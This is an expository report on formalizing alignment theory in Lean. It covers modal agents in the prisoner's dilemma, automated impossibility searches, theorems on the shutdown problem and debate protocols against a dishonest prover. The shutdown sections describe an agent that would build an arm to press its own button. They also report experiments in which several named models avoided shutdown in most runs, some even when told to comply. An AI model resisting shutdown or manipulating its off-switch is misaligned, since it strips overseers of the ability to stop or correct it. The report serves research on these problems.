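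Hsu and Xu independently found the same rule for a model without positional embeddings, the part of the input that gives a transformer each bit's position. Another group independently proved that parity on n bits needs exactly n heads. These results are some reassurance that the problem was defined naturally, which a proof assistant cannot check.

The second paper, *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2026), concerns training. Training adjusts a model's parameters in small steps to reduce its loss, a measure of its error. It can get stuck at a local minimum, where no small change reduces the loss even though a much better solution exists elsewhere. The paper studies tree tensor networks, which combine their inputs in a branching sequence of multiplications, and proves that if the network can represent the target exactly, every local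 minimum with the smallest possible norm has the lowest possible loss.

The norm measures the overall size of the parameters. For example, if a model multiplies its input by a·b, then a = 1 and b = 6 give the same model as a = 2 and b = 3, but the sum of squares is 37 for the first pair and 13 for the second. The smallest possible sum for a product of 6 is 12, when both are √6. Furman and colleagues give an example of a bad local minimum that does not have the smallest norm, so the theorem needs the minimum-norm condition.

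The researchers formalized two theorems, using Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 to write and review the Lean code. Comparator checked the proofs, and the researchers reviewed the two main statements and the definitions behind them, but not every line of the proofs. They left out a third result because it relies on areas of geometry outside the project's scope. Their Lean definition of the network uses a different formula from the one in the main text, and they explain on paper, not in Lean, why the two agree.

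Formalization exposed one gap in the written proof. The researchers shrink each connection in the network to the smallest width that can still represent the target. If the target is zero everywhere, that width is 0, which their definition of a network does not allow, so they added a separate argument for this case.

Both projects could base their definitions on existing mathematics, since a transformer's calculation is a published formula and a tree tensor network is a fixed sequence of multiplications. Furman and colleagues say only experiments can show whether we can learn anything about large models from these small ones.

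### Shared libraries and what they lack

Irving, Li and Zarncke each wrote their own definitions, and a shared library would spare the next person from doing the same. The most relevant one is CSLib, which is meant to do for computer science what Mathlib does for mathematics. Barrett, Chaudhuri and colleagues plan to include Turing machines with limited resources, randomized computations, and interactive protocols, in which several parties exchange messages (*CSLib*, 2026). Theorems about debate need all three. In February 2026, however, the team described the computer science available in Lean as quite limited. They knew of only one systematic attempt to formalize computational complexity in Lean, focused on "stochastic oracle computations", a description that fits Irving's code.

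CSLib's first tool for measuring running time counts only the steps that the programmer marks, so the count will be too low if the programmer forgets one. With every comparison marked, one can prove that merge sort, a standard sorting method, needs at most 24 comparisons to sort eight items. In Irving's code, a program can reach the oracle only through a query, so the count always includes every query, but it includes no other steps.

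The tool also cannot prove lower bounds on the time needed to solve a problem. Debate theorists need such results, for example to show that an honest player cannot refute an obfuscated argument in a reasonable time. Barrett and colleagues plan to add more detailed models of computation.

ArtificialTheorems is a smaller library on the theory of machine learning. *Updates*, by the library's pseudonymous creator, gasstationmanager, lists its contents, which include proofs that a common training method converges and that neural networks can approximate any function in a broad class. The library also covers proper scoring rules, which reward people for reporting the probabilities they believe.

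For example, suppose a forecaster believes that rain has probability p and reports q. The penalty is (1 − q)² if it rains and q² if it doesn't. The forecaster expects a penalty of p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which equals (q − p)² + p(1 − p). This is smallest when q = p, so the forecaster does best by reporting their true belief. Such rules are a natural starting point for theorems about honest AI systems, but they work only if someone eventually learns the outcome, and debate is meant for questions whose answers the judge can't look up.

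The creator, who is not a specialist in machine learning theory, keeps the theorem statements in a separate folder and checks the AI-assisted proofs against them with Comparator and a similar tool, SafeVerify. A companion project, VibeRegistry, lists formalizations from elsewhere, runs the same checks and lets human experts approve the statements. It doesn't require the entries to share definitions, and its creator admits that combining them could be messy.

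Game theory is a larger gap. *lunatic at large's shortform*, by a pseudonymous writer on alignment theory, describes it as almost completely absent from Mathlib, with only scattered attempts elsewhere. Anyone who formalizes a theorem about the equilibria of debate may therefore first have to define a game, a strategy and an equilibrium. If two people define these differently, neither can use the other's theorems until somebody proves that the definitions are equivalent.

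## Alignment questions that form a finite table

Participants in the Equational Theories Project could list every question before answering any. Two groups of alignment questions can almost be listed this way. One concerns what simple programs do when each can read the other's source code, and the other concerns which requirements on an AI system can be satisfied at the same time. The suggestion to organize these questions as public surveys is original analysis, as are the small calculations below without a cited source.

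### Four programs that read each other

In the prisoner's dilemma, a program that can read its opponent's code can be written to cooperate only with exact copies of itself. Two copies will then cooperate, but *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one copy makes the original defect against it.

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, replaced matching with proof. Their programs reason in Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. The four main ones are:

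- CooperateBot always cooperates.
- DefectBot always defects.
- FairBot, the proof-seeking program introduced earlier, cooperates exactly when PA proves that the opponent cooperates with it.
- PrudentBot cooperates exactly when PA proves that the opponent cooperates with it and PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot. PA+1 is PA with the extra axiom that PA is consistent, meaning that it never proves a contradiction.

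PrudentBot's second condition is meant to detect opponents that cooperate with everyone. All four are modal agents. A modal agent's move depends only on whether certain statements are provable, and these statements can concern only the opponent's moves against the agent itself or against simpler modal agents.

□P means "PA proves P". Löb's theorem says that if PA proves "if □P, then P", then PA proves P. This is surprising because it means that PA can't prove that its own proofs of a statement are sound unless it can already prove the statement.

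Let P be the statement "FairBot cooperates with a copy of itself". FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof of P, so "if PA proves P, then P" follows directly from its definition. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P, and both copies cooperate. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) repeats this derivation and adds the required assumption that whatever the formal system proves is true.

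Two FairBots cooperate even if their programs are not identical. Let A be "the first FairBot cooperates" and B "the second FairBot cooperates". By definition, □A implies B and □B implies A, so □(A and B) implies A and B. By Löb's theorem, A and B are both true. The argument also works for programs written in different programming languages, and for some pairs that use different formal systems.

### Working out a match

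Anyone can work out a match between modal agents without searching for proofs, by using a sequence of "worlds" numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. At world n, □P is true if P is true at every world below n. There are no worlds below 0, so every statement of the form □P is true at world 0. The agents' actual moves are the ones that persist as n grows.

The moves always settle. If □P is false at some world, then P is false at a lower world, so □P stays false at every higher world. *Modal combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* uses the fact that each □ statement changes its truth value at most once. So if nothing changes between one world and the next, nothing changes later, and a match with ten □ statements settles by world 10.

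The table shows three matches, with C for cooperate and D for defect.

| Match | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 and above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot, FairBot | C, C | C, C | C, C | C, C |
| FairBot, DefectBot | C, D | D, D | D, D | D, D |
| PrudentBot, CooperateBot | C, C | C, C | D, C | D, C |

FairBot cooperates at world 0 against anyone, because everything is provable there. When it plays a copy of itself, both also cooperate at every later world, because each one's opponent cooperated at all lower worlds. Against DefectBot, which defects at world 0, FairBot defects from world 1 on.

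PrudentBot takes longer to start defecting against CooperateBot. In this notation, its second condition is □(if PA is consistent, then the opponent defects against DefectBot). At world 0 even a contradiction is provable, so "PA is consistent" is false there, and that world can't make the condition fail. At world 2 the condition also depends on world 1, where PA is consistent and CooperateBot cooperates with DefectBot, so the condition fails and PrudentBot defects from world 2 on.

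The same method gives all sixteen entries. Each entry lists the row agent's move first, then the column agent's. In the last column, an agent gets 3 points for defecting against a cooperator, 2 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating with a defector.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | C, C | C, D | C, C | C, D | 4 |
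| DefectBot | D, C | D, D | D, D | D, D | 6 |
| FairBot | C, C | D, D | C, C | C, C | 7 |
| PrudentBot | D, C | D, D | C, C | C, C | 8 |

Without the extra axiom in PrudentBot's second condition, two copies of PrudentBot would defect against each other. With plain PA for both conditions, PrudentBot would have to count world 0, where any opponent of this kind, including a copy of itself, cooperates with DefectBot. The second condition would therefore fail from world 1 on.

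### From four agents to a complete list

The list of agents is finite if each agent can check only a fixed, finite set of facts about its opponent. Suppose an agent can check only whether PA proves that the opponent cooperates with it and whether PA proves that the opponent defects against it. PA may prove both statements, only the first, only the second, or neither. An agent is a choice to cooperate or defect in each of these four cases, so there are 2⁴ = 16 agents and 136 possible matches, including each agent's match against a copy of itself.

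Checking this list by hand shows that four of the 16 agents never cooperate with a defector. They are the agents that defect both when they can prove only that their opponent will defect and when they can prove nothing about its move. Of these four, only FairBot cooperates with a copy of itself.

One of the other three agents defects against its own copy and against FairBot. It cooperates if it can prove that the opponent cooperates and cannot prove that the opponent defects. The second condition seems redundant if PA is consistent, but it causes the defection. At world 0 the agent can prove both statements, so it defects, and the opponent never gets a proof that it cooperates. Such a proof would require PA to prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out if PA is consistent.

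Adding PrudentBot's second condition as a third question gives 2⁸ = 256 formulas. At most 128 of them behave differently, because the first two answers are never both yes when the third is no. PA proves both cooperation and defection only at world 0, where the third answer is always yes. So there are at most 8,256 matches. Four questions give 65,536 formulas and more than two billion matches, about a hundred times the number of implications among magma laws.

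Every entry in such a table is easy to compute. Barasz and colleagues wrote a program that checked their results, and *Modal combat*, an introductory post, notes that there is a quick way to evaluate any match. A program could also report which agents on the list behave identically, which cooperate with themselves and which can be exploited by another agent on the list. Lean could verify each entry by calculation. To connect the entries with proofs in PA, someone would also have to formalize the linking theorem, but only once.

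The interesting questions are about the whole table or about agents outside it. One such question is how many of the 128 agents behave like PrudentBot, which cooperates with itself and with FairBot, never cooperates with a defector, and defects against CooperateBot. Barasz and colleagues proved that none of the 16 can, because an agent that checks only moves against itself can't distinguish CooperateBot from a FairBot that cooperates with it at every world.

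*Modal SAT* studies the harder problem of finding the highest total score an agent can get by playing once against each agent on a given list, and how to find an agent that achieves it. This can be any modal agent, not just one on the list. A survey could record the best known score for each small list and the agent that achieves it, and contributors could compete to improve the score or prove it optimal.

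No list can establish which agent is best overall, though, because the ranking depends on which agents are included. Barasz and colleagues describe TrollBot, which cooperates with exactly those opponents that provably cooperate with DefectBot. If five agents that behave like TrollBot join the four in the table, CooperateBot gets 2 points from each of the five, while the other three original agents get 1. CooperateBot then leads with 14 points to PrudentBot's 13. More generally, if two modal agents ever behave differently, some third modal agent cooperates with one and defects against the other.

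Larger lists also contain opponents that take longer to cooperate. Barasz and colleagues' WaitFairBot agents always defect at worlds 0 to K, and afterwards cooperate if the opponent has cooperated since world K. Any modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails to reach mutual cooperation with WaitFairBot once K is large enough. *Modal combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* considers games where every action can be defeated by another. For any finite set of modal agents in such a game, it constructs a modal agent that defeats them all.

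### Searching for requirements that conflict

The other candidate for a survey is to take a list of requirements and find which combinations are impossible. Economists have already used computers this way. Geist and Endriss (2014), in *Automated Search for Impossibility Theorems in Social Choice Theory*, studied how to extend a ranking of single objects to a ranking of sets. For example, if a voter prefers Ann to Bob and Bob to Carol, would they prefer a tie between Ann and Carol or a win for Bob?

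Two principles seem reasonable for ranking sets of candidates. The first is that adding a candidate better than everyone in a set should improve the set, and adding one worse than everyone should make it worse. The second is that if one set is better than another, adding the same new candidate to both should not reverse the order. In 1984 Yakar Kannai and Bezalel Peleg proved that with six or more candidates, no complete and transitive ranking of the sets satisfies both.

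Geist and Endriss automated the search for results like this one:

1. They proved that if principles of a certain logical form conflict for some number of objects, they also conflict for every larger number. It is therefore enough to find the conflict in a small case.
2. For a fixed number of objects, they translated each principle into a formula with yes-or-no variables, such as "set A is at least as good as set B". Six objects require at most 4,005 variables.
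3. They gave the formula to a SAT solver, a program that looks for values of the variables that make a formula true. If none exist, the principles conflict.

For Kannai and Peleg's theorem, the solver took about five seconds, although there are roughly 1.5 × 10⁹⁷ possible rankings of the sets.

They then tested every combination of 20 principles for up to eight objects, nearly 8.5 million cases. At one second each, this would have taken about 100 days, but it took roughly one day because many answers followed from others. Any combination that contains a conflicting one also conflicts, and any part of a consistent combination is consistent. The search found 84 minimal conflicts, meaning combinations that become consistent if any one principle is removed. Of about a million possible combinations, 312,432 conflict, and each of these contains at least one of the 84.

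One of the conflicts involved four principles that other economists had claimed in 2000 were compatible. A correction appeared in 2003, but nobody had shown that the four could not be combined. Geist and Endriss also used a solver that outputs a proof for another program to check, for all conflicts except the five that first appear with eight objects.

### The shutdown requirements

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, listed what they wanted from the scoring rule of an agent with a shutdown button:

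1. The agent should shut down if someone presses the button.
2. It should have no incentive to prevent anyone from pressing the button.
3. It should have no incentive to press the button itself or cause someone else to.
4. It should build other agents only insofar as they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it should maximize the score that its programmers originally gave it.

Nayebi (2026) still uses a paraphrase of this list as a definition.

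The best design they examined, based on an idea of Stuart Armstrong's, compensates the agent when someone presses the button, so that the agent expects the same total either way. This agent meets requirement 1 and, on one reading, requirement 5, but fails the others.

Requirement 4 fails because the agent will not accept even a tiny loss in score to make the machines it builds obey shutdown commands. Requirement 3 fails because the agent can raise its expected score by arranging for the button to be pressed. Suppose a coin toss gives the agent 10 points for heads and 0 for tails, for an expected score of 5. The agent could build a small arm that presses the button if the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected score without a press is 10. The compensation makes a press worth 10 too, so the agent builds the arm. If an existing arm pressed the button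 after heads, the agent would want to remove it, which violates requirement 2.

In a survey, a design like this would correspond to a magma and the requirements to laws. This one design shows that requirements 1 and 5 do not imply requirement 4. But a computer can't search for conflicts until someone has stated each requirement exactly, and Soares and colleagues did not settle what would satisfy requirement 4. They asked how much time and effort an agent should spend on preserving its shutdown behavior, and noted that such effort is in tension with requirement 5.

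In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley gives more precise conditions on an agent's preferences over trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions, and over lotteries between trajectories.

| Condition | Meaning | Theorems |
|---|---|---|
| Option Set Independence | The preference between two options does not depend on what else is available | 1, 2, 3 |
| Transitivity | If X is at least as good as Y, and Y as Z, then X is at least as good as Z | 1, 2, 3 |
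| Backward Induction | The agent takes its own predicted next choice into account | 1 |
| Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation | The agent does not care in itself whether it tried to affect the button | 1 |
| Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries | Moving probability between equally good lotteries makes no difference | 1 |
| Better Chances | A higher chance of the preferred option is better | 1 |
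| Completeness | Of any two lotteries, at least one is at least as good as the other | 2, 3 |
| Pareto Indifference | Only the score at each step and the time of shutdown matter | 3 |
| Minimal Patience | In at least one case, the agent accepts less now for more later | 3 |

Thornley's first theorem extends the earlier argument about expected-score maximizers to any agent that meets the six conditions marked 1. If such an agent prefers one state of the button to the other, it will reliably try to bring that state about. The second theorem shows that agents able to tell better outcomes from worse ones will often have such preferences.

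The third theorem adds that patient agents will accept losses to act on them. For example, suppose an agent prefers discovering 3 facts today and 6 tomorrow to discovering 4 on each day, and prefers discovering 4 on each day to discovering 4 today and then being shut down. By transitivity, it would give up one fact today to avoid being shut down tomorrow.

### A conflict among three outcomes

Thornley illustrates the second theorem with an agent that discovers between 0 and 5 facts and has either a short or a long life. A smaller version needs only three outcomes. Let S be a short trajectory, L0 a long one with no discoveries and L1 a long one with a single discovery. Consider four requirements:

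- Usefulness: the agent prefers L1 to L0.
- Neutrality: it has no preference between S and either long trajectory.
- Completeness.
- Transitivity.

They can't all hold. By completeness, an agent with no preference between two outcomes must consider each at least as good as the other. So L0 is at least as good as S, and S is at least as good as L1. By transitivity, L0 is at least as good as L1, which contradicts usefulness. In Lean, with `w x y` for "x is at least as good as y", this becomes:

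```lean
theorem shutdown_conflict {T : Type} (w : T → T → Prop) (s l₀ l₁ : T)
    (complete : ∀ x y, w x y ∨ w y x)
    (transitive : ∀ x y z, w x y → w y z → w x z)
    (neutral₀ : w s l₀ ↔ w l₀ s) (neutral₁ : w s l₁ ↔ w l₁ s)
    (useful : ¬ w l₀ l₁) : False := by
  have h₀ : w l₀ s := (complete s l₀).elim neutral₀.mp id
  have h₁ : w s l₁ := (complete s l₁).elim id neutral₁.mpr
  exact useful (transitive l₀ s l₁ h₀ h₁)
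```

The type `T` can contain any number of other trajectories, so the conflict does not depend on there being only three.

A computer could find the conflict by checking all 2⁹ = 512 possible relations among three outcomes. It would also find that the conflict is minimal, because any three of the four requirements are compatible.

| Dropped requirement | Preferences that meet the other three |
|---|---|
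| Usefulness | Indifferent between all three outcomes |
| Neutrality | L1 over S, and S over L0 |
| Transitivity | L1 over L0, but indifferent between S and each of them |
| Completeness | L1 over L0, with S not comparable to either |

The last row is Thornley's own proposal. An agent with such gaps in its preferences can still work well within a life of any given length. *The Shutdown Problem* describes the proposal as work in progress and does not claim that it would be enough to keep an agent under control.

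*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also drops completeness, and it allows some outcomes to be infinitely worse than others. Such preferences can violate continuity, one of the conditions in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, so a survey should also list continuity.

Together, Thornley's nine conditions and the five requirements of Soares and colleagues would give 2¹⁴ = 16,384 combinations, far fewer than Geist and Endriss tested. The difficulty is the logical form of the conditions. Completeness and transitivity must hold for all lotteries, so a conflict among a few lotteries remains when more are added. Minimal Patience requires only that some case exists, and that case may lie outside the few lotteries a computer checks, so a conflict that depends on this condition might disappear when more are added. Even if a small case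 contains no conflict, a larger one may, as Geist and Endriss noted about their own search.

### How much depends on the wording

Small changes to a requirement can reverse an entry in the table. If neutrality required only that the agent never prefer a long trajectory to a short one, all four requirements would be compatible, since the agent could rank S above L1 and L1 above L0. That agent would seek its own shutdown, which violates requirement 3.

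People disagree about whether that is a fault. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, leaves out the requirement that an agent must not cause its own shutdown, because an agent whose actions would lead to a catastrophe perhaps should encourage people to stop it. Thorstad also argues that Thornley's first theorem omits the request to shut down. A dog that wants to eat something off the pavement may still drop it when told to, and an agent might likewise prefer to keep running but care whether it has defied a person who asked it to stop. If its history includes the request, the agent need not satisfy Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation.

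Thornley responds to such proposals that nobody could be confident of having trained the aversion strongly and generally enough. Thorstad replies that this matters only if the agent is already disposed to cause a catastrophe and to resist requests to stop, which would need a separate argument. A survey could include both versions of the condition and show which conflicts depend on the difference, though it can't settle the dispute.

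The definitions can also differ in what they test. *Human Control* (2023) describes the shutdown problem as a chain in which an agent's first decision influences a human instruction, the instruction influences the agent's second decision, and that decision influences whether the agent shuts down. An agent solves the problem if the expected benefit to the human is not negative. This test does not refer to the agent's preferences, so results for Thornley's conditions would not carry over without a further theorem.

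### How well the questions suit a survey

Bolan and colleagues thought five features of their problem had helped their project, and the table of modal agents has four of them. The goal is exact, the matches are separate, the rule for worlds takes only a few lines to learn, and existing software can do the work. The table lacks the fifth feature, variety in difficulty. One program could fill in the whole table, so volunteers would have nothing to claim until they reached questions such as the best score against a list of agents.

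Contributors could work separately on combinations of shutdown requirements, looking for either a conflict or an example that meets them all, and SAT solvers could handle many of the small cases. Some combinations would probably be much harder than others. But the goal isn't precise until people agree on formal versions of the requirements, and writing those takes knowledge of the literature on shutdown. Much of the work would therefore fall to reviewers, and the Equational Theories Project already had too few of them at the start.

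It would be sensible to first publish several versions of each requirement, then run the search on all of them. Geist and Endriss likewise included independence and several variants of it among their 20 principles. A version that conflicts with almost everything, or with nothing, is probably a bad formalization, and the survey would show this early.

### What a full table would not tell us about trained systems

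A trained language model has no row in the table of modal agents, because nobody can write its behavior as a short formula about what is provable. Barasz and colleagues call their setting artificial. It assumes that the players exchange source code with perfect reliability, and even versions of their agents with bounded proof lengths might need impossibly long computations. They conclude that their theorems show such cooperation is possible, not that it is practical.

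The shutdown theorems apply to any agent that meets their conditions, but whether a trained system meets them is an empirical question. *The Law of Stop* (2026), on the governance of AI agents, presents Thornley's theorems as evidence that the properties that make an agent useful can strengthen its incentive to manipulate the shutdown button. A table would show exactly which conditions produce that result, but it could not show that a given model has stable preferences.

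Even if a combination is consistent, there might be no known way to train an agent that meets it, and such an agent might perform too poorly to be worth using. Thorstad describes experiments in which Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained small agents to collect coins on a grid without favoring longer or shorter games. The agents learned both to collect coins and to avoid favoring either length nearly perfectly. Thorstad objects that such an agent chooses between game lengths at random, even when the longer game offers much more. If a short game offers 1 coin and a long one offers 100, the agent averages about 50, while an agent that always chooses the long game gets 100.

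The wording of an instruction can also matter more than any condition in the table. In an experiment that Thorstad reviews, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of math problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. With an instruction to comply, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When researchers at Google DeepMind told three leading models exactly how to let the shutdown happen, the models stopped resisting.

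## Alignment questions that need a proof plan, a problem list or a definition first

Most questions in alignment theory don't fit into a finite table of agents or requirements. Some have a proof on paper that volunteers could formalize from a blueprint. Others are open but precise enough for a problem database, and many still lack an agreed definition. Research on debate includes all three kinds. This classification is the report's own analysis, as are the worked examples and counts below that have no cited source.

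### An argument that nobody can refute

In the simplest kind of recursive debate, one AI system, Alice, breaks a claim into smaller claims. Her opponent, Bob, picks one he thinks is false, and they repeat this until the remaining claim is simple enough for a person to judge. The obfuscated arguments problem arises when Bob knows one of the smaller claims is false but can't tell which.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) gives an example about prime numbers. Let x be the product of two secret primes, each hundreds of digits long. The Miller–Rabin test quickly shows that x is not prime, but it doesn't reveal a factor. Suppose Alice claims that x is prime anyway, divides the numbers from 2 to the square root of x into ten ranges, and claims that none of them contains a factor. Exactly one of the claims about the ranges is false, and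 finding it amounts to factoring x, which no known method can do in a reasonable time. If Bob guesses, he has one chance in ten of picking the false claim. If Alice then divides the range he picked into ten again, and so on, he has one chance in 100,000 of guessing correctly five rounds in a row.

In prover-estimator debate, Bob assigns probabilities to Alice's smaller claims instead of having to find the flaw, and Alice has to point to a probability that is wrong. In the example, he can give each range a 90% chance of containing no factor. Alice can't find the false claim either, so whichever range she picks, Bob's 90% is about right on average and she gains nothing.

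### What the theorem guarantees

The debate works as follows. Whatever Alice gains, Bob loses.

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob states the probability that the answer is yes. A random draw with that probability produces an answer, and Alice earns a small reward if it matches hers.
2. Alice declares Bob's number too high, too low or about right, and lists smaller claims that together settle the question. Bob gives probabilities for these.
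3. A random draw from Bob's new probabilities settles the smaller claims and therefore the question. Alice gains if the result differs from Bob's earlier number in the direction she named, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
4. Alice picks one of the smaller claims, and they repeat steps 2 and 3 with higher stakes.
5. For the last claim, a human judgment replaces the random draw.

The stakes rise faster when the answer is more sensitive to errors in the smaller claims. Suppose the answer is whatever a majority of three reports support, and all three reports are correct. To overturn the majority, Bob has to claim that two reports are wrong at once. If he gives each report a 10% chance of being wrong, he can give each of the three possible pairs a 5% chance of being wrong together. This overturns the majority in 15% of draws, so the error grows by a factor of 1.5. The July 2026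 revision of the paper calls an argument ρ-stable if errors of at most ε in the smaller claims change the result by at most ρε. Here ρ is 1.5, and the stakes rise by that factor each round.

With one round of smaller claims, the stakes in the example are 4/9, 2/3 and 1. If Bob is honest and says 100% throughout, Alice earns 4/9, or about 0.44. Suppose he says 40% instead. Alice's expected first reward falls to 0.18, and she declares his number too low. Bob now has two main options:

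- He can admit that all three reports are correct. The draw then comes out in Alice's favor, and she gains 2/3 × 0.6 = 0.40.
- He can stick to his story and give each report a 40% chance of being wrong. Alice then gains nothing on average from the draw. But she picks a report, the judge finds it correct, and she gains 1 × 0.4 = 0.40.

Either way, Alice ends up with 0.58, and Bob would have done better to tell the truth. The rising stakes are essential because, if the stakes were 1 in every round, Bob would lose 1 by telling the truth but only 0.8 by sticking to his story.

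The theorem has two halves. The first, completeness, protects an honest Alice. If her argument is ρ-stable and she can answer every smaller claim, she earns at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ in a debate with d rounds, whatever Bob does. The second half, soundness, limits a dishonest Alice. For every strategy of hers, there is a strategy for Bob that keeps her average reward below

P/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η,

where P is the share of questions she answers correctly and η is as small as one likes. Bob's strategy needs more computation than Alice's, by a factor that depends on η. Soundness doesn't require stability, so an honest Alice with a fragile argument may lose, but a dishonest one still can't profit from obfuscation.

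Together, the two halves imply that Alice does best by answering almost every question correctly if Bob always plays his best response to her strategy. Game theorists call this arrangement, in which one player commits first and the other responds, a Stackelberg equilibrium.

The computation Bob needs grows very fast with q, the number of smaller claims in each round. The revised proof has a factor of 2³ᑫ, which is 512 for three claims and about a billion for ten. The proof also constructs Bob's strategy with a procedure that nobody could run because it requires the true answers, so it shows that a good strategy for Bob exists but not how to find one.

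### A blueprint for the proof

The written proof already consists of a few lemmas, which the following table turns into a rough blueprint.

| Piece | What it states | Builds on | Who could formalize it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | Repeated small corrections do almost as well on average as the best fixed choice | Nothing | Anyone who knows optimization |
| Indistinguishability | A small circuit can give probabilities that no test in a given set can tell from the truth | Gradient descent | The same people |
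| Soundness | Bob can limit Alice's reward | Indistinguishability and the rules of the debate | Someone who knows debate |
| Sensitivity | Stability equals a quantity already known in complexity theory | The definition of stability | Anyone who knows linear programming |
| Completeness | An honest Alice earns at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ | Stability and the rules of the debate | The arithmetic: anyone. The rest: someone who knows debate |
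| Equilibrium | Alice does best by being correct on nearly all questions | Soundness and completeness | Anyone, once both statements exist |

Some of the work requires no knowledge of debate at all. The arithmetic behind the example above, for any r = 1/ρ, is a small Lean theorem:

```lean
theorem lying_costs_bob (r ρ e₁ e₂ : ℚ) (hr : r * ρ = 1)
    (h₀ : 0 ≤ r) (h₁ : r ≤ 1) (he : 0 ≤ e₂) :
    0 ≤ r * (e₂ - ρ * e₁) + e₁ - r ^ 2 * e₂ := by
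  have key : r * (e₂ - ρ * e₁) + e₁ - r ^ 2 * e₂
      = r * (1 - r) * e₂ := by
    linear_combination (-e₁) * hr
  rw [key]
  exact mul_nonneg (mul_nonneg h₀ (sub_nonneg.mpr h₁)) he
```

Here e₂ is Bob's error on the main question and e₁ is his error on the smaller claim Alice picks. The third line is the least Alice can gain from his lie. The terms with e₁ cancel, which is why it made no difference in the example whether Bob stuck to his lie.

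Before volunteers could start, an expert would have to define the debate, a circuit that consults another player's strategy, and what it means for Alice to be able to answer a claim. Irving's existing Lean code would help with some of these definitions. The blueprint has only about six pieces, two of which need someone who understands the protocol, so it would suit a handful of people rather than the fifty who contributed to the Equational Theories Project.

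### One item that becomes a yes-or-no question

UK AISI publishes its open problems as the research agenda of its Alignment Project. The agenda's page on computational complexity lists 34 subproblems, ten of them about debate. Only two of the 34 are already stated as claims to prove. One is a computational version of the conjecture that any outrageous-looking coincidence in mathematics has a reason behind it.

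The other concerns the procedure that nobody can run. UK AISI suspects that any way of constructing Bob's strategy takes exponential time, and asks for a proof or a counterexample. A precise version could read as follows:

*If one-way functions exist, then no algorithm can do the following. It receives a circuit for Alice's strategy, random samples of the questions, access to the human judge, and a number η > 0. In time polynomial in the size of the circuit, 2ᑫ and 1/η, it outputs a strategy for Bob that keeps Alice's average reward below P/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η.*

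One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Much of cryptography assumes that they exist, because nobody knows how to prove without assumptions that problems of this kind have no fast algorithm.

The agenda leaves several of these details open. An algorithm that can read Alice's circuit may succeed where one that can only query her fails, and an algorithm that also receives the correct answers to the sample questions has an easier problem. Each choice gives a different question, possibly with a different answer. The database entry should therefore contain several versions of the question, as many entries in Formal Conjectures do.

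### One item that does not

Debate also needs evidence that a person can trust. An argument that rests on several independent pieces of evidence is stable, because a mistake in one of them does little harm. UK AISI asks how to determine in practice whether pieces of evidence are independent.

Suppose nine reports support a claim, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that most of them are wrong is about 0.09%. If they all rely on the same dataset and are wrong exactly when it is faulty, the chance is 10%. Alice chooses which reports to cite, and she may know about the shared dataset when Bob and the judge do not.

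Probability theory defines independence exactly, so one could write a formal statement today. But that definition presupposes the probabilities, which are what people disagree about. UK AISI expects the right notion to differ between, for example, experimental results and philosophical arguments. It is hard to see what proof or counterexample would settle the question. Yet safety can depend on the answer. Brown-Cohen and his co-authors warn that if developers use many pieces of evidence to make arguments stable, the guarantee against a dishonest Alice requires the evidence to be really independent, which the debate doesn't check.

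### Debate theorems of 2026

Several groups proved new theorems about debate in 2026, some of them directly relevant to the agenda. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) simplified the protocol. Alice still breaks her claim into smaller ones, but now she also states which of them are true. Bob can then either show that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses, or pick one of the smaller claims to debate next.

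For example, Alice claims that most of 99 papers support a conclusion, and says that 66 do. If there is no majority, at most 49 papers support the conclusion, so at least 17 of her 66 are wrong. If Bob checks one of the 66 at random, he has at least about a 26% chance of catching her. If she had said that only 50 did, a single wrong paper would overturn her majority claim, and Bob's chance could be as low as 2%. He would then object that the argument is too sensitive.

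If the rules limit ρ to 4, Bob has at least a one in four chance in each round, and so at least a one in 64 chance of exposing a lie over three rounds. A few hundred repetitions of the debate are therefore almost certain to expose a lie, whereas checking everything would mean looking at 99³ = 970,299 claims.

This rule also defeats the false proof that x is prime. One wrong range out of ten overturns that proof, so its sensitivity is 10 and Alice loses at once. If x is prime, she can instead use the Miller–Rabin test, which depends on a chosen number called the base. A prime passes for every base, while a composite number passes for at most a quarter of them. "x passes for most bases" is therefore a stable argument, and Bob can refute it quickly if it is false.

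In the new protocol, honesty is each player's best strategy whatever the other does, and this guarantee holds for every question. Brown-Cohen and his co-authors had proved their guarantee only on average over many questions and wrote that they believed this limitation was necessary, but it turned out not to be for this class of problems. Bob also no longer needs the impossible procedure, because he can compute good probabilities for his picks. UK AISI's question about that procedure is still well defined, but the answer now matters less. A database of such problems would need a way to mark questions that a later result has bypassed.

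Li and colleagues also proved that a protocol that can learn about human judgment only by asking for judgments needs on the order of ρᵈ questions, about as many as their own protocol uses. To do better, theorists will have to assume something about how people judge.

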